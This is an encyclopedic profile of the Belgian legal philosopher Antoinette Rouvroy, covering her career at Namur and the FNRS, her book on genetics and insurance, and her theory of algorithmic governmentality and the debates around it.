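# Antoinette Rouvroy: career, main works and advisory roles

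## Education, research posts and teaching

Antoinette Rouvroy is a Belgian jurist and legal philosopher at the University of Namur. She studies how institutions' use of predictions about individuals affects law and the people who live under it. Her doctoral thesis and the book based on it dealt with predictions from genes. Since then she has written mostly about predictions from digital data, and she coined the term "algorithmic governmentality" for governing that relies on them. She has also worked on data protection law and advised public authorities, including the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

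The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "governmentality" for ways of governing that shape how people conduct themselves, beyond commands and punishment. An energy company governs in this sense when it prints the neighbours' average consumption on every household's bill, which leads some people to turn the heating down although they don't have to. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, an interview she reworked for the Belgian journal *La Revue nouvelle*, Rouvroy (2016) summarised the older regimes of power that Foucault had described. A sovereign can kill people or leave them alone. Discipline works on the mind, until people internalise the norm and apply it to themselves. Biopower, the power to "make live or let die", is directed at keeping people alive. Rouvroy intends her own term, "algorithmic governmentality", as an addition to Foucault's list, and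 she says that the newer regime has not fully replaced the older ones.

Profiling means using statistical patterns in data to put a person in a category, in order to predict or influence what the person does. For example, a supermarket may send coupons for baby food to customers whose loyalty cards show that they bought nappies. It doesn't know whether they have a baby, only that such customers tend to buy baby food, so a grandfather who once bought nappies for his daughter will get the coupons too. Wrong coupons do little harm, but Rouvroy takes her example from hiring. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, software given that fact will produce "performance profiles" that favour men, and an employer can then treat the result of old prejudice as objective data.

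### Law degrees and the doctorate

Rouvroy took the candidatures in law (at the time, the first cycle of a Belgian law degree) at Notre-Dame de la Paix in Namur, now the University of Namur. She completed the degree at the Université catholique de Louvain. Her University of Namur staff page, *Antoinette Rouvroy*, lists high distinction at both institutions but gives no years. The publisher's note on her *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance* adds a fellowship at Louvain's Center for Philosophy of Law and places it before her time abroad, so the philosophical side of her work probably started there.

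In 2000 she went to the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, a postgraduate and research institution founded by European states. From there she made a long visit to the science and technology studies unit at the University of York, in England, where researchers study how scientific knowledge develops and how it and society shape each other. She also made a long visit to the Centre for Intellectual Property Policy at McGill University in Montreal. According to the University of Namur, her work at all three places mainly examined how an inflated belief in the predictive power of genes and a neoliberal style of government, which relies on markets and individual responsibility, produce and support each other.

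She defended her thesis, *Human genetics and justice*, on 6 March 2006. Wojciech Sadurski of the EUI supervised it, and Olivier De Schutter of Louvain co-supervised. Some biographical notes date her research in Florence, York and Montreal to between 2000 and 2005, while the University of Namur's research portal dates the doctorate from 2000 to 2006. Both can be right if she finished the research in 2005, before the defence.

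### Back to Namur

By 2007 Rouvroy was working at Namur again, in the Centre de Recherche Informatique et Droit (CRID), now called the Research Centre in Information, Law and Society (CRIDS). The university's law faculty, economics faculty and computer science institute founded it jointly in 1979, and it was one of the first centres anywhere for the law of information technology. The jurist Yves Poullet directed it from its creation until 31 August 2010, according to the University of Namur's *Yves Poullet*. The University of Namur's *Research Centre in Information, Law and Society (CRIDS)* lists telecommunications, intellectual property, e-health, cyber-security, privacy and algorithmic governance among the centre's topics. The last two are the closest to Rouvroy's own work.

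Rouvroy started on research contracts, and her staff page mentions European ones from 2007. The earliest project under her name on the research portal ran from May 2007 to June 2009 and concerned the safe and ethical use of RFID tags, small chips that respond to a radio signal so that a scanner can identify the object carrying them. Two short contracts on profiling, for the Council of Europe, followed in 2008 and 2009. The publisher's note on her book, written around this time, describes her as assistant professor of law and language and research fellow in information technology law.

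In 2016, Rouvroy said that she had begun with genetic tests and what their supposed predictive power meant for equality of opportunity in jobs and insurance, and had then become interested in statistical methods that use masses of digital data. Her material changed more than her question, since both the tests and the statistical methods let an institution judge people in advance.

### A fund's employee inside a university

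Since 2008 Rouvroy has held a permanent post from the F.R.S.-FNRS, the Fund for Scientific Research of French-speaking Belgium. The FNRS is a foundation in Brussels that pays researchers to work in universities, so they answer to both the foundation and their university.

The FNRS's *Rules and Regulations Open-Ended Fellowships* (2025) sets out the current terms, which may differ in detail from those of 2008. The researcher signs an open-ended, full-time contract with the fund, whose board is the employer. The research must take place at a university in French-speaking Belgium, unless the fund agrees to another institution, and the researcher must observe the host university's rules and discipline. A permanent member of a university's staff has to sponsor the application, but once appointed, the researcher is independent of the sponsor and can apply for funding without one. Annual reports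 on the work go to the fund, with a copy to the head of the host institution. Under the FNRS's *Rules and Regulations Financial and Social Provisions for the Open-Ended Fellowships* (2023), the fund sets the salary scale and arranges a supplementary pension, while the university's calendar determines the length of the holidays.

These posts are scarce. The fund appointed sixteen new researchers at this level in 2025, spread over five universities. Candidates may apply at most three times and must have held their doctorate for no more than ten years, with extensions for parents. Rouvroy got her post two years after defending her thesis. Françoise Smets, the fund's president, argued in FNRS.news' *Passion, engagement et audace* (2025) that neighbouring countries envy Belgium this kind of career because it is devoted to research but still based in a university. Smets was promoting her own institution,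 but the arrangement does help explain how a jurist could spend well over a decade on one philosophical theme without a professor's full teaching load.

Rouvroy is a *chercheuse qualifiée* (the feminine of *chercheur qualifié*), the first of the FNRS's three permanent grades, followed by *maître de recherches* and *directeur de recherches*. The fund's magazine, FNRS.news (2019), gave her that title in October 2019, and her current staff page at Namur uses a literal translation, "qualified researcher". The FNRS's official English names for the first two grades are "Research Associate" and "Senior Research Associate", but the English version of its *Permanent position (R3) and promotion (R4)* translates them as "Qualified researcher" and "Research Master".

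The word "senior" in her biographies comes from her title at CRIDS. In a single sentence, Namur's research portal describes her as "permanent research associate" at the FNRS, which is her grade at the fund, and "senior researcher" at CRIDS, which describes her standing in the research centre and does not indicate a promotion. Combining the two titles produces "senior research associate", a grade that neither the FNRS nor the university gives her. Under the present rules she could have applied for it from about 2015 or 2016, but promotion is never automatic, and the magazine's 2019 entry shows that she did not hold it by then.

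Some sources also call Rouvroy a professor. The CCCB's *Antoinette Rouvroy* (2023), a speaker's note from the Barcelona cultural centre, lists her as a professor in Namur's philosophy department. Cairn.info's *Antoinette Rouvroy*, an author page on a French-language journal platform, lists her as "Professor and Research Associate". The fund's rules probably explain this. They bar its researchers from also belonging to a university's academic staff, but those who teach may, with the fund's permission, use the title that goes with the teaching. So she can hold the title of professor for her teaching while employed as a research associate.

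The English version of Rouvroy's staff page mistranslates FNRS as the "National Federation of Researchers of the French National Research Foundation", a body that does not exist. The page also has "his dissertation" instead of "her dissertation", so a machine probably translated it. A Council of Europe biography has nearly the same text in correct English, with "Fund for Scientific Research" and "Research Associate".

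### The project of 2008

When Rouvroy took up the post, the fund's newsletter published a page on her plans. The university's repository lists the page as Rouvroy (2008), *Droit et gouvernance polycentrique des technologies normatives*, roughly "Law and the polycentric governance of normative technologies". "Polycentric" means that rules come from many sources, including the state. A "normative technology" is a device or system that steers behaviour, whether or not people have voted on the direction.

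The project started from the observation that digital technology was spreading through physical space and turning the world into data, and that many kinds of public and private arrangements had begun to govern people as a result. The aim was to examine whether law still had a distinct role. Rouvroy's working hypothesis was that law differs from economic, technological and other social norms. If so, it might provide a basis for confirming their legitimacy or declining to. She first proposed contestability as a criterion for lawyers to judge norms that no parliament has debated: a norm has a better claim to legitimacy if the people subject to it can challenge it.

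Technology can weaken this criterion by shaping people's habits and expectations. People who have grown used to a device may never think of objecting to it, or may object to no effect. A court therefore cannot infer much about consent from an absence of complaints, because the device itself may have changed whether people object.

Rouvroy gave two cases. In the first, technology comes to the "rescue" of the law by making physically impossible what the law had only made illegal. With an ordinary speed limit, a driver rushing someone to hospital can break the limit, then pay the fine or tell a judge why it should not apply, and enough such cases may lead somebody to change the rule. A car that cannot exceed the limit enforces the rule perfectly, so these cases never arise. In the second case, which she thought more insidious, systems routinely profile their users without forbidding anything.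 Surveillance becomes ordinary, people who don't fit an unstated norm are disadvantaged in some way, and people conform to that norm without ever having seen it.

The second case anticipates her later writing. The first is easier to challenge, because people can see that the car will not go faster and can campaign against the device before or after a government imposes it. Someone who does not know that a profile exists cannot campaign against it. The 2008 plan did not solve this problem. It proposed looking for new alliances between law, science and technology that would encourage people to influence how their society pictures and organises itself, but did not say what those alliances would look like. It described contestability as only a first lead and named no others.

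The same page included three short questions for the new appointee. Rouvroy said her research was driven by an interest, inspired mainly by Foucault, in how ways of making knowledge shape perception and experience, and how both relate to the exercise of power. She chose the robots in Isaac Asimov's novels as the figure that embodied the spirit of her research. The choice was apt because these robots have built-in laws that, in principle, they cannot disobey.

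At Namur, she led a project on algorithmic governmentality with Thomas Berns from July 2013 to June 2017. From October 2019 to September 2022, she supervised B. Bedessem's project on whether citizen science, in which members of the public take part in research, challenges scientific objectivity.

### Teaching and the Francqui Chair

The FNRS limits research associates to three hours of teaching a week, or 90 hours a year. Rouvroy teaches a course at Namur on applied ethics for digital technology, *Questions d'éthique appliquée au numérique*, which her staff page lists for every academic year from 2023-2024 to 2026-2027. She also lectures part-time at Sciences Po in Paris, in its master's programme on innovation and digital transformation. Current rules allow teaching abroad for up to half a day a week, with the consent of both the fund and the rector.

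In 2019-2020 Rouvroy held the Francqui Chair at the University of Liège. The chair is a temporary honour rather than a professorship, and its holder is a scholar whom a Belgian university invites from elsewhere to give a short series of lectures. The University of Liège's *Florence Caeymaex, Francqui Chair at the KULeuven* describes a typical case, in which Leuven invited a Liège philosopher and FNRS research associate to give five lessons. Rouvroy kept her post at Namur throughout. The Francqui Foundation's *Titulars of the Francqui Chair prior to September 2025* (2025) lists her under legal sciences and dates her inaugural lecture, "La gouvernementalité algorithmique: une analytique du pouvoir à l'ère des Big Data" ("Algorithmic governmentality: an analytics of power in the age of big data"), to 5 March 2020.

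## The doctoral thesis and the book on genetic information

The full title of Rouvroy's thesis is *Human genetics and justice: sustaining uncertainty: genetic enlightenment and the metamorphoses of governance*. "Genetic enlightenment" is her term for the promise that knowledge of genes will make each person's health, behaviour and identity transparent and calculable. Her two supervisors sat on the examining board with Thomas Lemke, a sociologist at Wuppertal who writes on Foucault, and Francesco Francioni, an international lawyer at the EUI.

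Routledge-Cavendish published Rouvroy's thesis as *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance: A Foucauldian Critique*. The hardback came out on 20 December 2007 with a copyright date of 2008, so library catalogues give either year. The first part of the book covers how scientists produce genetic knowledge and how genetics became a way of seeing people, and the second covers insurance.

### From genes to personal responsibility

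Rouvroy begins her argument with how scientists, companies and politicians presented genes. When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he meant a unit of calculation and warned against treating it as a physical thing. Rouvroy traces how biologists came to treat genes as physical things anyway, and then as the set of instructions for an organism. The usual view was that each gene coded for one protein. Humans make about 90,000 kinds of protein, so biologists expected at least as many genes, but humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

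The Human Genome Project, the international effort that began in 1990 to map and sequence human DNA, raised expectations further. In June 2000 the project's leaders, together with the company Celera, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, announced a sequence of 90 per cent of the part of the genome that contains genes. Only 28 per cent of that sequence was finished, and it had about 150,000 gaps. By 2004 there had been three more announcements of completion. Rouvroy thinks the early celebrations were obviously aimed at funding and public support, and she was struck by how well faith in genetics survived the lack of promised treatments. Regulators have since approved gene therapies for several severe diseases, which weakens her point about treatments but does not bear on her doubts about prediction.

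Rouvroy (2008) set out those doubts in *Which Rights for Which Subjects*, a handbook chapter from the same period. People with a predisposing gene may never develop the disease, which can also occur in people without any known one. Huntington's disease is an exception, since a positive test means that the person will develop it. Her main example is a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of both heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. A carrier can lower the risk of heart disease by giving up smoking and eating less fat, but she wrote that a carrier could do nothing about Alzheimer's. A patient who takes the test to learn about his risk of heart disease may therefore also learn of a risk that he can't reduce.

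Even a weak genetic prediction changes how people see a risk. Working conditions, income and pollution all affect a person's chance of falling ill, but a genetic test measures none of them and places the risk in the person's own body. Healthy people become patients before they fall ill, and each acquires what Rouvroy calls a "future self" that they can no longer ignore.

Once a risk is seen as a fact about one person, it seems natural to ask that person to manage it. Some ethicists go further and argue that people have a duty to know their genetic risks. The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes argued that autonomy cannot justify refusing information, because people must be informed to govern themselves. Rouvroy responds by citing Isaiah Berlin, who held that knowledge can take away more freedom than it gives. A young man who learns that he will develop Huntington's disease can plan for it, but he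 loses every plan that depended on not knowing. Whether he is freer on balance depends on his circumstances, so she rejects any general rule that more information means more autonomy.

Rouvroy doubts that leaving the decision to the patient, as genetic counsellors usually do, settles the worry about pressure. Drawing on Foucault, she argues that society partly shapes people's wishes, so a patient can choose freely and still choose what everyone already regards as responsible. She also notes an inconsistency in the law. If people had a *right* to know their genetic risks, the state might have to pay for the tests, whereas a *liberty* to know means only that nobody may stop them from finding out, not that anyone has to help. The idea of a moral duty to know is hard to reconcile with a system in which most people must buy the test themselves.

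Rouvroy finally extends her argument about responsibility to the welfare state. Social insurance had shifted attention from who was at fault for an illness to how to share its cost. She follows the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon in thinking that neoliberal government partly reverses this shift, because people now accept solidarity only if it comes with control over personal behaviour. She calls the result the "moralization" of risk. A woman who could have taken a test and changed her habits, but didn't, has a weaker claim on other people's money when she falls ill.

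This step is the least secure because it concerns what voters and governments will support, and in the chapter Rouvroy bases it on social theory rather than evidence about public opinion. Genetic risk can also strengthen solidarity, because nobody chooses their genes, a fact Rouvroy herself uses to defend social insurance. In *Your genes in insurance*, Van Hoyweghen and Rebert traced the regulation of European life insurance and described genes as generators of solidarity as well as objects of discrimination.

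### Risks that relatives share

Another problem with holding individuals responsible for their genes is that their genetic information isn't only about them. If a woman and her maternal grandmother both test positive for the same BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, their results show that the woman's mother almost certainly carries it too, whether or not she wanted to know.

American courts have disagreed about what doctors should do in such cases. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), the Florida Supreme Court held that a doctor's duty to warn extends to a patient's children, but that the doctor fulfils it by warning the patient. In *Safer v. Pack* (1996), a woman with hereditary colon cancer sued the doctor who had treated her father decades earlier, and a New Jersey court held that a doctor may have to warn relatives directly. The state's legislature narrowed this duty the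 same year, allowing doctors to warn relatives only with the patient's consent or after the patient's death.

In a related case in 2003, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled on a woman's attempt to keep her dead father's medical records out of a national health database. The court held that she could not opt out on his behalf but could block the transfer on her own, because the records would allow others to infer things about her. It also found that removing names and addresses was not enough, since age, profession, marital status and place of residence together can identify a person.

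Rouvroy disagrees with writers who conclude that genetic information belongs to the family and that confidentiality within it no longer matters. She argues that patients would trust their doctors less if they expected them to inform relatives, which would harm both the patients and public health. A genetic family also differs from a social one because it includes an anonymous sperm donor but leaves out a husband or a foster child. She doesn't offer a general rule for these conflicts, but uses them to argue that neoliberal policy relies on a self-contained individual who owns and manages his risks, while genetics makes such an individual harder to identify.

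### Co-production

Rouvroy relates genetics to welfare cuts through "co-production", an idea from science and technology studies which means that a science and a social order help to bring each other about. She does not say that one simply caused the other. *A Critique of Genetic Enlightenment* (Rouvroy, 2006), the abstract of her thesis under another title, compares the two to "parts of the same metabolism".

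The promise of calculable personal risks makes it look feasible to price insurance person by person, and makes a common pool look outdated, as if it were needed only when nobody could tell people's risks apart. Conversely, a government that moves people into private insurance creates companies with a reason to want predictions. Markets in tests, patents and medicines attract investment to genetic research, which gives the researchers who depend on it a strong incentive to promise more prediction. The Human Genome Project also funded some of the work on its own ethics. It set aside about 3 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, a share that later rose to 5 per cent at the US National Institutes of Health, and Rouvroy observes that the project was thereby framing the issues it raised.

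The central claim of Rouvroy's book is that genetics and neoliberalism together encourage people to see social and economic arrangements as fixed, beyond the reach of democratic debate, and individuals as unusually easy to change. If asthma is common in a district beside a motorway, for example, people take the motorway as a given and expect the residents to get tested and look after their lungs. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that genetics encourages fatalism.

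Britain, France, Germany and Japan all took part in the Human Genome Project while keeping universal health cover, so a country can invest heavily in genetics without giving up shared insurance. This evidence casts doubt on co-production in a strong sense, where neither side could thrive without the other. It is consistent with a more modest version that Rouvroy also states, in which genetic tests only intensify an existing tendency to shift responsibility for illness from society to individuals, rather than starting a revolution.

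### The insurance argument

An invented example shows what insurers and their critics disagree about. A thousand people each want €50,000 of life insurance for the same period. Of these, 100 have a 30 per cent risk of dying in that period and 900 have a 5 per cent risk. The insurer should expect 30 deaths in the first group and 45 in the second, so it would pay out €3.75 million in total. Ignoring costs, interest and profit, a shared premium is €3,750 each. If a genetic test can separate the groups, and the insurer charges each group its own expected cost, the high-risk people pay €15,000 each and the low-risk people €2,500.

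Insurers make two arguments for using the test. One is that people with private insurance should, in fairness, pay in proportion to their risk. Under the shared premium, each low-risk customer pays €1,250 more than his own expected cost, and each high-risk customer pays €11,250 less.

The other argument is adverse selection, which the philosopher Martin O'Neill attributes to unequal information. Someone who knows that she is at high risk, when her insurer doesn't, has good reason to buy extra cover at a price too low for her risk. Suppose the 100 high-risk people have taken the test, the insurer isn't allowed to ask about it, and each buys €100,000 of cover instead of €50,000. At the old price, the insurer collects €4.125 million and expects to pay out €5.25 million. To break even, it has to charge about €4,770 for every €50,000 of cover. Some low-risk customers then leave, which raises the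 average risk of those who remain, and the price goes up again. How far this goes in practice depends on how many people take tests, how much the tests reveal and how much cover customers can buy without being asked questions.

Opponents reply that people will avoid useful tests for fear of higher premiums, that genetic data are too private to share with insurers, and that those with bad results will become a "genetic underclass" without jobs or insurance. Rouvroy objects that both camps argue over who may see the results without questioning the future they assume, in which most people have taken genetic tests, the results matter to actuaries, and basic insurance is increasingly private.

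The invented figures partly support her. They assume a test that predicts much better than most real ones, yet 45 of the 75 deaths occur in the low-risk group, and 70 of the 100 people who paid €15,000 outlive the policy. An actuary would correctly answer that a premium only has to be right on average. Weak prediction alone therefore doesn't defeat the insurers' case, but it does mean that a small real difference between groups can't justify a large difference in price, and that a high-risk label is a poor guide to what will happen to any one customer.

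### Special laws for genetic data

Many legislatures responded by forbidding insurers to use genetic information. Such laws rest on "genetic exceptionalism", the idea that genetic data need different treatment from other medical data. Rothstein writes in *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism* that Thomas Murray coined the phrase on the model of "HIV exceptionalism", and that nearly every American state has banned genetic discrimination in health insurance since 1990.

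Rouvroy devotes a chapter of the book to practical and normative arguments against these laws. The usual practical objection is that nobody can clearly separate genetic information from other medical information. A high cholesterol reading may reflect an inherited disorder, and a question about a parent's cause of death is a crude genetic test. The usual normative objection compares two people with the same 30 per cent risk, one because of a gene and the other because of a childhood infection. A ban on using genetic data protects the first from a €15,000 premium but leaves the second to pay it, though neither is to blame for the risk.

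In 2000, the Belgian law journal *Journal des Tribunaux* published Rouvroy's critical discussion of the Belgian legislature's "prohibitionist" position on insurers' use of genetic test results. The Belgian insurance act of 4 April 2014 still bans insurers from using these results, although lawyers dispute whether the ban covers inherited conditions that have already produced symptoms.

Rouvroy argues for keeping universal, compulsory cover. A private insurer has a legal right to turn away bad risks, and even a responsibility to its other customers and its shareholders to do so. Compulsory social insurance treats a bad gene as bad luck, no more a person's fault than losing a job in a recession. It also prevents adverse selection because, as O'Neill points out, low-risk people cannot leave a compulsory pool. The words "sustaining uncertainty" in the thesis title fit this position, since people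 who don't know who will need help have a reason to insure everyone.

The answer works better for health care than for life insurance. People buy life insurance voluntarily and choose the amount, so a country with universal health cover still has to decide what a life insurer may ask.

### Reception

BioNews, a British news service on genetics and fertility, reviewed Rouvroy's book when the paperback appeared. The reviewer found the pages on insurance the most interesting because they contain the strongest arguments for universal health cover. The reviewer also praised Rouvroy for explaining Foucault's ideas so that readers who don't know his work can follow them.

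The same review objects that Rouvroy examines the development of neoliberal thought less closely than genetics. The final chapter, on the changing social role of private insurance, partly answers this, but it covers one institution and not the wider body of ideas. The review also objects that Rouvroy begins by doubting that genetic risk will become predictable, yet her conclusion depends on its being predictable, because it defends the welfare state as protection against the consequences of prediction.

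That second objection is weaker than it looks. Rouvroy can argue conditionally that even if the tests worked as promised, that would be a reason to keep universal cover, and the review of her book describes the argument in nearly those terms. Insurers can also exclude people based on predictions that turn out to be poor. The objection does hold for the scale of the danger, because fewer people will need protecting if the tests stay weak and insurers recognise it.

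Jacopo Martire of King's College London, writing in the *King's Law Journal* in 2010, called Rouvroy's book a "tour de force" and admired its range and the variety of its theoretical tools. The source for these comments is the publisher's advertising, which quotes only praise. According to the University of Namur, the book was nominated for the 2009 Hart Socio-Legal Prize for Early Career Academics.

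## The account of algorithmic governmentality and its collaborators

Rouvroy and Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher, examined how computers can continuously collect data from people who are busy with something else, use it to make predictions, and act on those predictions without telling anyone. A genetic test, by contrast, requires a sample and usually the person's consent. Rouvroy and Hildebrandt edited *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* (2011) together.

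"Autonomic computing" is IBM's name for systems that configure, repair and protect themselves without an operator, much as the autonomic nervous system keeps the heart beating without conscious control. In the volume, philosophers of law and of technology ask what would happen to human agency once such systems surrounded people and adapted to them. The question matters to lawyers because courts hold people responsible for what they did, which assumes that they were the ones who acted. If a car brakes because its software predicts that the driver is about to fall asleep, and the car behind hits it, it is hard to say whose act caused the collision.

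Rouvroy called her own chapter "Technology, Virtuality and Utopia". IBM had promoted its systems with organic metaphors, as if they were the next natural stage of evolution. She replied that even "autonomous" machines depend on their initial design and carry their designers' expectations and views of the world, a point Rouvroy and Berns (2013) recall in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*. Rouvroy takes the word "virtuality" from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and uses it for what a person could do or become but hasn't. She later compared its role for a person to that of utopia for a group. An environment arranged in advance, like the car with a built-in speed limit in her 2008 project, can close off these possibilities.

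### A plane ticket to Pisa

Thomas Berns, a philosopher at the Université libre de Bruxelles, had written a political history of statistics, and he and Rouvroy had published together since 2009. Their 2013 article in the French journal *Réseaux* is the fullest statement of algorithmic governmentality and Rouvroy's most viewed article on Cairn.info. They define the concept as a rationality that relies on automatically collecting, aggregating and analysing masses of data to model and anticipate possible behaviour and influence it in advance.

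In one of their examples, a traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days, and the airline's site shows a price of €180. She tries another company and finds nothing cheaper, and when she returns to the first site half an hour later, the price has risen to €230.

The process starts with bulk data collection. The airline records her search, the departure date and her return to the site. People mostly leave such traces behind rather than deliberately hand them over. Firms and governments store the traces by default, before anyone knows how they will be used, so people have little to consent to. Each trace is also trivial, so few people mind leaving it, and because nobody meant it as a statement, it seems that it can't be a lie.

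Software then looks for correlations. It might find that customers who want to leave within days and who return within the hour tend to buy at a higher price. Nobody has to suggest this beforehand or explain it afterwards. Rouvroy and Berns object to forgetting that a correlation is not a cause, not to correlations themselves. They think that politics consists partly in refusing to act on correlations alone, as a society does when it pools risks. Prices that tracked each person's risk exactly and in real time would, they write, destroy the idea of insurance. Rouvroy's earlier book on genetics raised the same worry.

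In the last step, action, the site gives the traveller the profile of a "captive traveller" and adds €50 to the price, though the ticket still costs €180 from another computer with another IP address. The increase alarms her, and she hurries to buy because she expects the price to keep rising. The airline has changed what she sees without ordering or forbidding anything, and she doesn't know that the profile exists.

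Rouvroy and Berns present this as a scenario about an unnamed company and give no measurements. Fares also rise when other customers buy the cheapest seats, so a test would have to compare the fares shown on two computers at the same moment, many times. The example explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how often airlines use it.

### Averages and agreed categories

The article is dedicated to the memory of Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, and its contrast with older methods owes much to him. Desrosières held that statistics always depend on conventions. Before an office can count the unemployed, for example, it has to decide whether to include someone who works four hours a week. People can use the resulting figure as a reference in public debate, but they can also dispute the figure itself by questioning the definition. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet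 built his science around the "average man", which he treated as both a description and an ideal. Because people knew what this average was, they could set themselves against it.

Profiling seems to do without either. The category of captive traveller comes from the data and can change from day to day without anybody having to defend it. Because the software uses all the data, including outliers, it appears to treat a businessman and a cleaner alike. Its advocates cite this disregard for social categories as a reason to prefer it to human judgement. In a later debate, *Des machines et des hommes* (Rouvroy and Ehrenberg, 2021), Rouvroy gave a counterexample from credit scoring. People with little money shop in cheap supermarkets, and so do people who have trouble repaying their debts. Software that uses shopping habits to assess risk will give all of these supermarkets' customers worse scores,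 although nobody programmed it to look for poverty.

The claim that no hypothesis comes first needs qualifying, and Rouvroy and Berns partly do this. They accept that these systems respond to a demand and that people design them with a purpose in mind. In the 2021 debate, Rouvroy also listed the choice of what an algorithm should optimise as a source of bias. In the Pisa example, someone at the airline decided that the software should maximise revenue. That decision is a convention in Desrosières's sense, and customers or a regulator could dispute it even if nobody can explain the individual profile.

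### A government that bypasses the subject

Rouvroy and Berns are concerned that power no longer needs to address people as subjects, meaning people who can give reasons for what they do and answer for it. They reject two common views of personalisation, that technology has put the individual at the centre of everything and that it is dissolving the individual. They point out that social networks keep many people almost obsessively busy producing a self, and that a device which makes trivial choices for its owner may free the mind for better things.

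The data are "infra-individual", fragments too small to mean anything about a person, and the profiles are "supra-individual", patterns across many people. The traveller appears in neither, and the software does not need her reason for travelling. Older forms of power had to involve people in some way. Confession required them to examine their souls, and laws are made public before anyone is punished under them, so people can obey them, break them or argue about them in court. A person has no such relation with what the authors call her "statistical double". Their main complaint is therefore that the double is too detached from the people it represents, whereas the usual complaint is that somebody has stolen people's private information.

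Mistakes do not disrupt such a system either. If the traveller refuses to pay €230, her refusal becomes another piece of data that improves the model. Screening for fraud or terrorism aims to miss no real case, so the people who run the system don't count a false alarm as a failure, however many innocent passengers they stop.

The paper's strongest claim is that this kind of norm seems to make disobedience impossible, but its own example suggests otherwise. A traveller who guesses what is going on can switch computers and pay €180. She can also complain to a newspaper, which starts an argument that was not part of the model. The claim is more convincing where a person can't try again from another computer, as with a loan application or an airport check.

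### Simondon and the common

In the second half of the article, Rouvroy and Berns ask what emancipation would require, drawing on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. He held that an individual is the provisional result of a process he called individuation, and rejected the view that finished individuals exist first and then enter into relations. The process needs a tension between things that do not fit together. Sight is a standard example. The two eyes receive slightly different images that cannot be superimposed, and the brain resolves the mismatch by seeing depth, which neither image contains. Simondon called this kind of mismatch "disparation".

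Profiling looks like a practical version of this philosophy because it too works on relations rather than finished individuals. It also resembles the "rhizome", a network without a centre or a hierarchy that Deleuze and Félix Guattari had proposed as a means of opposing oppressive structures. One could therefore expect profiling to free people, and Rouvroy and Berns grant that it does away with the average man and the hierarchy he belonged to.

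They doubt that this liberation leads to anything. A person with a hundred profiles is still isolated, because every profile refers back to her own habits. Offers reach her before she has formed a wish, so she has less occasion to form one. Above all, the system is directed against the unpredictable, which in Simondon's account is where anything new begins. When software treats every mismatch as an error to correct, people have no tension to resolve.

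They conclude that "the common" needs protecting, meaning a space where people have to address one another because they differ. They prefer this to strengthening individuals' ownership of their data, an approach they consider ineffective and badly founded. They admit that they have not resolved their own questions, and they name no institution that would provide such a space. A court hearing comes close, since the airline and the traveller would each have to state a case that the other could answer.

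Rouvroy and Berns continued this work in their joint project from 2013 to 2017, with the statistician Dominique Deprins as co-investigator. Besides algorithmic governmentality, the project's full title mentions how reality is turned into numbers, contemporary forms of governmentality, and "new factories of the subject". Deprins brought knowledge of the methods, which mattered because their argument depends on how data mining differs from earlier statistics.

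### The debate with Stiegler

On 7 October 2014 Rouvroy presented her account at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, in a seminar run by Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. The journal *Socio* printed the exchange as *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015).

Rouvroy illustrated the stakes with an example from insurance. Life insurers could search online forums for customers who suffer domestic violence and charge them more, since they are more likely to die early. This is perfectly rational if everyone should pay for their own risk. Rouvroy objected that society owes these people solidarity, and that an insurer who turns them away treats them as if they were almost dead already. She distinguishes such "pre-emption" from prevention, which deals with the causes of harm, for example by stopping the violence. Pre-emption leaves the causes alone and rearranges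 what is possible for the person.

She also named three things that digitisation does not capture and that could support resistance. The first is the past that never happened, such as failed projects and unrealised utopias, because sensors record only events that took place. The second is the future, and the third is what calls for human mercy, such as misery and pity. A judge can take these into account, but a computed risk of reoffending gives the judge a motive not to, because anyone who releases a prisoner against a computed recommendation bears personal responsibility if the prisoner offends again.

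Stiegler called her analysis extraordinarily effective and necessary, but he disagreed with her about the remainder. He thought that everything can be digitised, and that the important question is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He used Kant's distinction between the understanding, which analyses, and reason, which decides. Machines can take over the work of the understanding, he argued, but it is a mistake to believe that this is enough, as the magazine editor Chris Anderson did in 2008 when he announced that correlations had made theory obsolete. Stiegler cited Alan Greenspan, who admitted to American legislators a few months later that he had been wrong to trust automated models of the market, some of them built on only twenty years of data.

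Their remedies differed accordingly. Stiegler thought that a society that automated everything would destroy itself, because people without jobs cannot buy what the machines produce. He wanted to "de-automate" the technology rather than ban it, with digital tools that make room for interpretation, and to use the time automation saves for collective thinking.

Rouvroy accepted the distinction between understanding and reason, and agreed with Stiegler that law can never be reduced to fact. She partly conceded his point about the remainder, replying that birth, illness, death and physical suffering cannot be digitised "for the moment", and that they matter because they make people feel for one another. Stiegler's position is safer, since better sensors could shorten her list but would not affect his argument. She added that data mining is a symptom of a certain laziness, a readiness to let algorithms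 decide. She placed her hope in disagreement, which obliges people to deliberate, and in law taken seriously "in all its aridity", with its own ways of establishing what counts as true.

### Ehrenberg, and the charge of exaggeration

Alain Ehrenberg, a sociologist at the French research centre CNRS, had studied how people use the machines for help. In the 2021 debate, printed in the psychiatric journal *L'Information psychiatrique*, he described a workshop at the university hospital in Nantes where autistic teenagers work in pairs to program a small robot that acts out a story they have written. They have to adjust to each other and ask an engineer for help. Some families saw abilities in their children that they had not suspected. For Ehrenberg, such a machine serves as a coach and extends people's autonomy.

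Ehrenberg observed that Rouvroy saw a government of surveillance where he saw exercises in autonomy. He did not think the two views contradicted each other, because they concern different uses and different levels of study, and Rouvroy agreed that everything depends on the use. They also agreed about "nudges", small changes to people's surroundings that steer a choice without persuading anyone, such as a subscription that renews automatically unless the customer cancels. Ehrenberg quoted a British report that described the aim as changing behaviour without changing minds. When he asked whether this was alienation, Rouvroy answered "not necessarily", but she considered nudging far more paternalist than its supporters admit, because it deprives people of the chance to work out, even afterwards, why they acted.

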